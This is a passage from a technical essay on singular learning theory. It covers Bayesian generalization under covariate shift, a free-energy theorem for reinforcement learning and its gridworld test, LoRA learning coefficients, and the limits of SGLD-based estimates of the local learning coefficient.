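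The one-weight regression model with output wx and noise variance 1 shows the effect. Let the mean square of x be s in training and t at test time. The posterior for w has variance 1/(ns), so the average excess loss on test data is

t/(2ns) = (t/s) · λ/n.

If the test inputs are three times as large as the training inputs, the error is nine times λ/n.

In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues established an upper bound on the error of Bayesian learning in this setting. They found that lower-order terms, which one can ignore when the distribution stays the same, become important when it changes. This can happen in the regression model, whose free energy contains ½ log n + ½ log s. Adding an example from the training distribution increases only the first term, by 1/(2n). Adding one from the test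 distribution also changes the mean square s, so the second term contributes (t − s)/(2ns), for a total of t/(2ns). In *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (2008), Yamazaki and Watanabe report that experiments supported the theory and that the model's basis function had a large effect in some cases.

If the model can reproduce the true output distribution at every input, the excess loss is an average over inputs of a quantity that is never negative. So if no input is more than M times as likely at test time as in training, the excess loss at test time is at most M times the excess loss on the training distribution, or about Mλ/n.

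Without such an M, the error can shrink more slowly than 1/n. Suppose the output is wx₁ + w³x₂, the true output is zero, and x₁ is always zero in training. Then λ = 1/6, and the training data determine w³ to within about 1/√n, which leaves w uncertain by about n^(−1/6). On test inputs with nonzero x₁, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

If the model can't reproduce the outputs, the error may not vanish as n grows. Suppose we fit wx to the true function x² with x uniform on [0, 2], then test on [1, 2]. The best weight is 1.5 for training and 1.607 for testing. Using the training weight raises the test loss by 0.013 for every n, which exceeds λ/n once n reaches about 40. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure for covariate shift adaptation*, explain that maximum likelihood is no longer consistent under covariate shift. Weighting each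 training example by the ratio of the test density to the training density restores consistency. In the example, inputs above 1 get weight 2 and the rest get weight 0. But in the posterior, an example with weight 2 acts like two copies of the same example, so the λ/n law does not carry over unchanged to the weighted posterior.

### Reinforcement learning: a posterior over policies

The same weighting makes a theorem for reinforcement learning possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. The weights w determine a policy, which gives the probability of each action after each observation. One episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, observations and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The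 regret G(w), which replaces the excess loss K(w), is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return.

Trajectory τᵢ comes from the policy with weights wᵢ, which can differ from one trajectory to the next. To estimate the regret of other weights w from these data, Elliott and colleagues weight each trajectory by how much more likely it is under w:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ).

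Here q_w(τ) is the probability of τ under the policy w, and g(τ) is the best expected return from the starting state of τ minus the return that τ achieved. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving a product of ratios of action probabilities under the two policies. For fixed wᵢ, the expected value of Gₙ(w) equals G(w).

Rewards don't define a likelihood, so Elliott and colleagues adopt a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost). This gives a generalized posterior, proportional to exp(−nβGₙ(w))φ(w). For a small enough neighbourhood U of a suitable local minimum w₀ of the regret, they prove that

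−log ∫_U exp(−nβGₙ(w)) φ(w) dw = nβGₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of G(w) − G(w₀) on U. The theorem also extends Watanabe's result that the average training loss under a tempered posterior reveals λ, but it has no counterpart of the λ/n law.

### The conditions of the reinforcement learning theorem

The trajectories are independent but not identically distributed, so the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. Elliott and colleagues use Lyapunov's version, which allows different distributions as long as no small group of terms dominates the sum. If the terms' variances are all above a positive constant and their moments of order 2 + δ are all below another constant, Lyapunov's ratio is at most a constant times n^(−δ/2), which goes to zero as n grows. The rest of the proof follows Watanabe's.

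The new condition is that g(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory that some policy can produce, which means no trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. Under this condition, an optimal policy produces only trajectories with g = 0, so every term of Gₙ is zero at that policy. Relatively finite variance also follows if the probability ratios are at most M, because each weighted term then lies between 0 and M·max g, so its mean square is at most M·max g times its mean, G(w). Near an optimal policy, the noise is small enough that the random factor in Watanabe's formula becomes a constant.

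Random rewards can break the condition. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. Every policy is optimal, so G is zero everywhere, but a winning gamble has g = −1. If the data come from a policy that gambles half the time, nGₙ is zero for the policy that never gambles and has a standard deviation of √(2n) for the policy that always gambles. At 10,000 trajectories, that standard deviation is 141, far more than any λ log n term for one weight. Nagayasu and Watanabe found the same √n behaviour for sources with two best distributions, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that this result could be a starting point for studying random environments.

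At a local minimum that isn't global, the new condition does not guarantee relatively finite variance, so that property has to be verified separately. This matters because agents often spend long periods at suboptimal policies.

The theorem also requires a compact W, a positive analytic prior and a policy family that is analytic in its weights. A network with analytic activations gives such a policy family when there are finitely many states, actions and observations. The moment conditions also hold because the number of trajectories is finite, as they do for language models with a finite vocabulary.

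Most networks choose actions through a softmax. If every optimal policy chooses certain actions with probability one, a softmax with finite weights can approach an optimal policy but never equal it, which violates another assumption, that the model contains one. The regret then approaches its infimum only as the weights go to infinity, as the loss does in the one-weight classifier whose label is always 1.

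### Policies that depend on earlier data

Elliott and colleagues write that w₁, …, wₙ can be any sequence, and suggest using the weights the learning algorithm passes through. However, their proof treats the sequence as fixed in advance. In real training, each update depends on the trajectories collected so far, so later policies and their trajectories depend on earlier trajectories. The trajectories are therefore not independent, and Lyapunov's theorem no longer applies.

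Part of the argument still holds, because the weighted term for trajectory i still has mean G(w) given everything before that trajectory. A central limit theorem for martingale differences could therefore replace Lyapunov's, as for realizable sequence models, but the paper does not prove one that holds for all weights at once.

The proof also requires the sequence wᵢ to converge to weights that are not optimal, whereas successful training converges to optimal ones. As the policy that generates the data approaches an optimal one, it almost stops taking some actions, and the probability ratios for policies that do take them grow without limit. If the generating policy takes an action with probability 0.001, a candidate that takes it half the time gives a trajectory with that action a probability ratio of 500.

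Large ratios also occur early in training. If the generating policy picks one of four moves at random, it follows any particular ten-step path with a probability of about one in a million. For a candidate that always follows this path, the ratio on that trajectory is about a million. The bound M on the ratios is finite here, but the formula may become accurate only at very large n.

Actual training also differs from this posterior in how it uses trajectories. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Elliott and colleagues use in their experiments, estimates each gradient from a fresh batch of trajectories and then discards the batch, whereas the posterior keeps all trajectories and reweights them. Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how the posterior relates to stochastic gradient descent.

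### The gridworld experiment

Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open grid of 11 × 11 cells. Reaching the cheese in T steps gives a return of γ^(T−1), with γ = 0.98 in the main experiment. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it is equally likely to be in any cell. (The caption of the main figure gives the share of corner episodes as about a third, but the stated mixing parameter of 0.6 implies 40%.)

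The regret fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. The local learning coefficient, which the researchers estimated by sampling near the trained weights, rose sharply at each drop. The table shows the coefficient's mean over 25 independently trained models.

| Phase | What the agent does | Estimated local learning coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
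| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Of the 25 models, 23 went through all three phases. With other settings, some runs skipped the second phase, including all runs with γ = 0.99 and a mixing parameter of 0.6 or 0.7. Within the third phase, the estimate declined gradually while the policy stayed almost the same. The norm of the weights grew steadily throughout rather than in steps. A test on the 23 runs rejected a linear relation between the coefficient and regret (p ≈ 0.0001), so the coefficient is not just a rescaled regret.

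These results agree with what the free energy formula predicts for a Bayesian learner. If policy 2 has a lower regret than policy 1 but a higher λ, the posterior prefers policy 1 up to a critical number of trajectories n*, which satisfies

n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret).

A second-phase policy heads for the corner even when the cheese is not on the way. Elliott and colleagues connect this with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal simpler than the intended one.

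The timing does not fit the formula, though. The estimates of λ for the first two phases differ by 98. We can bound the difference in regret from below by counting the episodes in which the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both, but not in the top row or left column. These make up 12% of episodes. The first policy misses the cheese in at least half of them, and the second always reaches it within 18 steps. The regrets therefore differ by at least 0.04, so n* is at most about 23,000 trajectories. Each update uses 9,600 trajectories, so a Bayesian learner would switch within three updates. The researchers' fit to their runs gives about 990 updates, or 9.5 million trajectories, for this transition.

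The prior contributes a constant to the free energy, but that constant would have to be about 400,000 to explain this delay. The experiment therefore supports the qualitative predictions that Elliott and colleagues set out to test, which are the order of the phases and the rise in complexity. It does not show that the posterior determines when the agent moves from one phase to the next.

The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the trained network, which uses ReLU and max-pooling and chooses its actions through a softmax. The first two phases are not global minima, so relatively finite variance would need a separate check for them. Gradient descent eventually left both plateaus, which suggests that they may not be local minima.

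### Fine-tuning as a second stage

Fine-tuning switches from the pretraining distribution to a new one for comparatively few examples. We could apply the theory to both stages together, but the fine-tuning data would hardly move the posterior. Suppose we fit the model N(w, 1) to a million examples with mean 0 and then 1,000 with mean 1. The posterior centre moves only to 0.001, while gradient descent with step size 0.01 reaches 0.99 after 500 of the new examples.

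It is more useful to treat fine-tuning as a new learning problem, where q is the fine-tuning distribution, n counts only the fine-tuning examples, and the prior is centred on the pretrained weights. Watanabe's conditions then have to hold for the new data. The width of the prior is a modelling choice, because nothing in the training code corresponds to it. At realistic sample sizes, the posterior depends strongly on this width.

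Pretrained weights are usually not a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, so the local learning coefficient of that loss is not defined there. It can describe the weights only after fine-tuning has converged.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small update. It replaces an m × d weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is m × r, A is r × d and r is small. The frozen weights are then part of the model. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, study LoRA's learning coefficient under Watanabe's conditions. They approximate the network as linear in the update, which is reasonable if the update is small.

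The coefficient depends on the layer's input activations and on how sensitive the network's output is to changes in the layer's output. For example, let W be 2 × 2 and r = 1, and suppose that the pretrained network already fits the new data. If the rest of the network responds to both outputs of the layer, K is comparable to

(b₁² + b₂²)(a₁² + a₂²),

so λ = 1 and m = 2, whereas half the number of trained parameters is 2. If later layers ignore the second output, b₂ drops out of K, and λ falls to 1/2. The update has the same form in both cases, and only the frozen network differs.

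Ferry and colleagues describe the general case with a covariance matrix built from the activations and sensitivities. If this matrix is nondegenerate along the directions that low-rank updates can take, λ equals the known value for reduced rank regression. If it is degenerate along those directions, some updates have no effect on the predictions, so λ can change, and its smallest value may occur at an update whose rank differs from that of the true one. In their experiments on multilayer perceptrons and transformers, the covariance varied strongly between layers and could be degenerate overall without being degenerate along the directions that low-rank updates can take.

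## Measuring the learning coefficient when the conditions are not met

No theorem covers a ReLU network trained on web text, but researchers estimate its local learning coefficient anyway. They sample weights near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises. This gives a number for any network whose loss has a gradient, whether or not the number has the meaning it would have under Watanabe's theorems.

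### The estimator

Lau and colleagues start from the local free energy formula. Rearranging it gives λ ≈ (Fₙ − nLₙ(w*))/log n, where w* is the trained weight vector and Fₙ is the free energy of a small ball around it. Computing Fₙ directly is infeasible for a large network, so they replace it with an average over the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n.

The second term is a Gaussian that keeps the samples near w*, and γ sets its strength. The estimate is

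λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) under p − Lₙ(w*)].

To see why this works, write N = nβ and ignore the noise in the training loss. By the volume law, ∫ exp(−NK) φ dw is about cN^(−λ)(log N)^(m−1). The derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to N is the average of K, so

N · (average of K) ≈ λ − (m−1)/log N.

At a million examples, N is about 72,000. For the loss a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the left side is 0.42.

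β has to be small because of noise in the training loss. In a regular, realizable model with d weights, the lowest training loss is on average d/(2n) below the training loss of the true weights. The estimate at the true weights therefore averages (d/2)(1 − β) instead of the correct d/2. This average is zero at β = 1 and 7% too low at β = 1/log n with a million examples. Watanabe proved that the bias vanishes as n grows if β is proportional to 1/log n and his conditions hold. In practice, w* comes from training on the same data. Lau and colleagues note that this uses the data twice, but they saw no harm from it in their tests.

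The Gaussian term also affects the result. A direction u in which K = ½hu² contributes

½ · Nh/(Nh + γ)

to the estimate, so directions with curvature h well below γ/N hardly count. With γ = 1 and a million examples, that threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step moves the weights by

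(ε/2) [−nβ · (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ε is the step size. After an initial period, the estimator averages the batch losses along the path. None of these steps checks analyticity, independence or the variance condition.

### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices without any activation function, are the largest networks with known learning coefficients, thanks to a formula by Aoyagi. In 2024, Furman and Lau compared estimates with this formula on networks with up to 100 million parameters, drawing the depths and widths at random and reducing the rank of about half the matrices. The estimates agreed closely with the formula at every size, both at the true weights and at weights found by stochastic gradient descent. However, the formula gives the global coefficient, the smallest of the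 local ones, and Furman and Lau acknowledge that the minima they sampled could have larger local coefficients.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity. The most degenerate minima they constructed have a local coefficient equal to the global one, and a separate calculation gives the exact local value at the others. That calculation takes too much computation for large networks, so they tested the less degenerate minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. They compared five samplers, each with a million examples, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, and counted only the last tenth of the steps. The table gives the results for the small networks.

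| Sampler | Most degenerate minima | Less degenerate minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Underestimates | Accurate |
| SGLD with step sizes adapted to each weight (RMSProp and Adam versions) | Slight overestimates | Systematic overestimates |
| Two samplers with momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT) | Accurate on average, more scatter | Accurate, less scatter |

On larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, the adaptive samplers did best. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs at that step size failed numerically. Picking the right step size also required knowing the true learning coefficient.

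When the true learning coefficient is unknown, Furman and Lau recommend computing the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step, and choosing a step size for which this probability averages 0.90 to 0.95. (Their instructions for adjusting the step size are reversed: if the probability is too low, the step size should be reduced.) The loss along the sampling path should also be flat, because the estimate is still too low if the loss is slowly rising. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version of SGLD because it fails visibly when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong values in a small transformer trained on text.

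Even for deep linear networks, no theorem guarantees that the sampler works. Standard proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly, but the loss of a network with k layers is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its gradient has degree 2k − 1. For example, if p is proportional to exp(−cw⁴), a step without noise moves w by −2εcw³. Once |w| exceeds 1/√(εc), each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They also note that their Gaussian is not confined to a compact set, so their runs fall outside Watanabe's theorem.

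These benchmarks have a polynomial loss, finite best weights, a realizable source and independent examples, so they don't test the effects of kinks, weights that grow without limit, unrealizable sources or dependent data. Deep linear networks also lack some forms of analytic degeneracy. Their local coefficient is always half the number of independent constraints that define the set of best weights. For the output w³x with a true output of zero, that rule would give 1/2, but λ is 1/6.

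Furman and Lau tested a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs. SGLD agreed with a sampler that uses the full training set, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers target the same distribution, so the agreement shows that small batches are harmless in this network, but not that the average they estimate equals a volume exponent.

Urdshals and colleagues offer compressibility as an independent check on estimates of the learning coefficient in language models. Among training checkpoints of the Pythia models, those with higher estimates tolerated less compression, and for quantization the relation was linear over much of training. But quantization moves the weights slightly, and the estimator measures how much the loss rises under small moves like these. The estimates would therefore probably correlate with tolerance to quantization even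 if no volume law held.

### Five checks for a network without a known answer

The calculations in earlier sections suggest five further checks. They are a proposal, not an established protocol, and each would detect a different failure.

**The volume can be measured directly in a small ReLU model.** If the true function is known, K can be computed accurately. Weights are drawn uniformly from a ball around the solution, and those with K < ε are kept. Under the volume law with m = 1, the fraction of these that also have K < ε/2 tends to 2^(−λ) as ε → 0. For the earlier example in which two ReLU units together reproduce one, the fraction should be 0.40 if λ = 4/3 and 0.50 if λ = 1. With 10,000 independent draws kept, the standard error is 0.005. For smaller ε, the draws can come from a random walk inside the set K < ε.

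If the volume law holds, the exponent should settle as ε shrinks, though slowly if the multiplicity is above 1. For a²b² it is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at 10⁻⁸. In the one-weight classifier with a Gaussian prior of width 1, it doubles from about 9 to about 18 over the same range, a sign that the best weights lie at infinity. If the exponent falls to zero, a positive volume of weights does at least as well as the solution. This happens if training stopped early or if a ReLU unit is off for every input. If the exponent settles at a value other than λ̂, the sampler is inaccurate or nβ is too small. This check uses only K, so it cannot detect dependent data or a failure of the variance condition.

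One check is to retrain the network with GELU in place of ReLU. In the earlier network v·relu(wx) with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the unit is off for every input at v = 0 and w = −1. With a million examples and γ = 1, the estimated learning coefficient there is about 0.004. With GELU it is about 0.44, because the GELU unit never switches off completely. If a gap like this persists across several random seeds, the ReLU coefficient depends on exact zeros, and results for analytic networks don't carry over. Several seeds are necessary because retraining also finds different solutions. Agreement at one sample size is weaker evidence, because the earlier softplus example matches its ReLU limit only up to a certain n.

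**One check is to vary the localizing strength γ and the ball size.** If w* is a minimum and the volume law holds nearby, the estimate should stay roughly constant over some range of γ. The table gives the expected estimates for a million examples, ignoring noise in the training loss, for the network abx at a = ½, b = 0 and for the one-weight classifier after training stops at w = 7.

| γ | Network abx, local λ = 1/2 | Classifier stopped early |
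|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | −63 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −23 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | −0.4 |

At γ = 1, the samples for abx reach the origin, where the multiplicity is 2. At γ = 10,000, the Gaussian restricts b too much. The estimate is correct in between. For the classifier, the estimate doesn't level off over any range of γ, and it is negative because weights on one side of w* have a lower loss. One can also replace the Gaussian with a ball and reject every step that leaves it, which matches the theorem's compact W. If the estimate keeps changing as the ball grows, this suggests that the samples are reaching other solutions or drifting towards infinity.

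**Varying n and β** can show whether noise is affecting the estimate. The shape of K affects the estimate only through the product nβ. The noise also depends on n, and at fixed nβ it shrinks as n grows. So if the estimate changes with n while nβ stays fixed, noise is responsible. In Watanabe's plane example, where the variance condition fails, λ is 1/4. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the estimate at the training minimum is close to 1/2, because the noise moves that minimum to a point where the loss is quadratic. At the true best weights, the same settings give about −3 on average. With a billion examples and the same nβ, the estimate at the training minimum is close to 1/4.

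If the estimate changes with nβ at a large fixed n, K does not yet follow a single power law at that scale. This can happen even if every condition holds.

Resampling a data set by document instead of by token can show how much dependence between tokens reduces the information it contains. For each token, one computes log [p(token|w*)/p(token|w)], given the text before it, where w is one sampled weight vector. These values are then summed over data sets resampled with replacement, first by single tokens and then by whole documents. If the sum's variance is nine times as large when resampling by document, the data set contains only about a ninth as much independent information as its token count suggests. The ratio of the two variances should be near 1 if w* reproduces the source and no document repeats another. Grouping near-duplicate documents before resampling extends the check to copied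 text.

This check is necessary because λ̂ does not always reveal dependence between examples. In a regular model, the estimate at the training minimum is d/2 for any large data set, however dependent its examples are.

### Does the infinite-data limit matter?

If *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is right that the infinite-data learning coefficient is a poor guide in practice, then finite-sample effects matter more than whether a network meets the asymptotic conditions.

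The effect can be large even in a regular model that meets every condition. Suppose K = ½Σhᵢwᵢ² with 1,000 weights, and the curvatures hᵢ are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹². Then λ = 500, but with γ = 1 the estimator gives about 202 at a million examples and 320 at a billion. It approaches 500 only when n is far above 10¹².

One reply is that the estimator already measures the finite-sample quantity. Its samples have an average excess loss of λ̂/(nβ), so it describes the loss surface at that height rather than in the limit ε → 0. In the example, if the prior is a Gaussian of width 1 centred on the best weights, the Bayesian error at a million examples is about 232/n. The estimate of 202 is much closer to 232 than λ is. Lau and colleagues mention the learning capacity, a separate measure that they describe as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient.

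Lau and colleagues compare values between similar models because nobody knows the true values for networks such as ResNet18, and Hitchcock and Hoogland score samplers on whether they put networks in the right order. Even if only comparisons matter, the order can depend on the sample size. Suppose one solution has ten directions of curvature 1 and another has a hundred directions of curvature 10⁻⁸. Their estimates are 5 and 0.04 at a million examples, but 5 and 50 at 10¹² examples.

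The objection is therefore right about λ as a predictor at realistic sample sizes, but it does not make λ̂ useless. λ is attractive because it does not depend on how the network is parametrized. A finite-sample estimate can, since rescaling a weight changes its curvature hᵢ but not γ. Furman and Lau rescaled adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and found no change in λ̂, but they had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand for each factor.

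### From the posterior to gradient descent

Even if a network meets every condition, gradient descent need not find the solutions where the posterior concentrates. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the image data set CIFAR-10 and found lower estimates of the learning coefficient with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. Test accuracy rose as the estimates fell, while the training loss reached zero in most runs. The estimates therefore reflect a difference between solutions that the training loss does not. But the posterior has no learning rate or batch size, so the theory does not predict this pattern.

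Staged learning provides some evidence of a link. When deep linear networks start from small weights, gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points, and the rank of the network's output increases from one to the next. Furman and Lau tracked a modified version of their estimate and found that it rose at each drop in the loss. The gridworld agents in the previous section showed the same order of events, but their transitions came far later than the posterior would predict.

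*Math for AI safety* suggests starting on this open problem with deep linear networks. The local learning coefficient is not defined at a saddle, because nearby weights have a lower loss. One candidate replacement is the volume exponent of the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This exponent is at most 1, whatever the number of weights d. Near a saddle, the loss equals the saddle's value on a surface of dimension d − 1, and the weights whose loss is within ε of that value fill a volume at least proportional to ε. So this candidate cannot keep rising from one saddle to the next, as the estimates do.

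The survey also cites Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Their derivation makes a connection between training and the posterior plausible, but it does not show that a long training run ends in the regions where the posterior concentrates.
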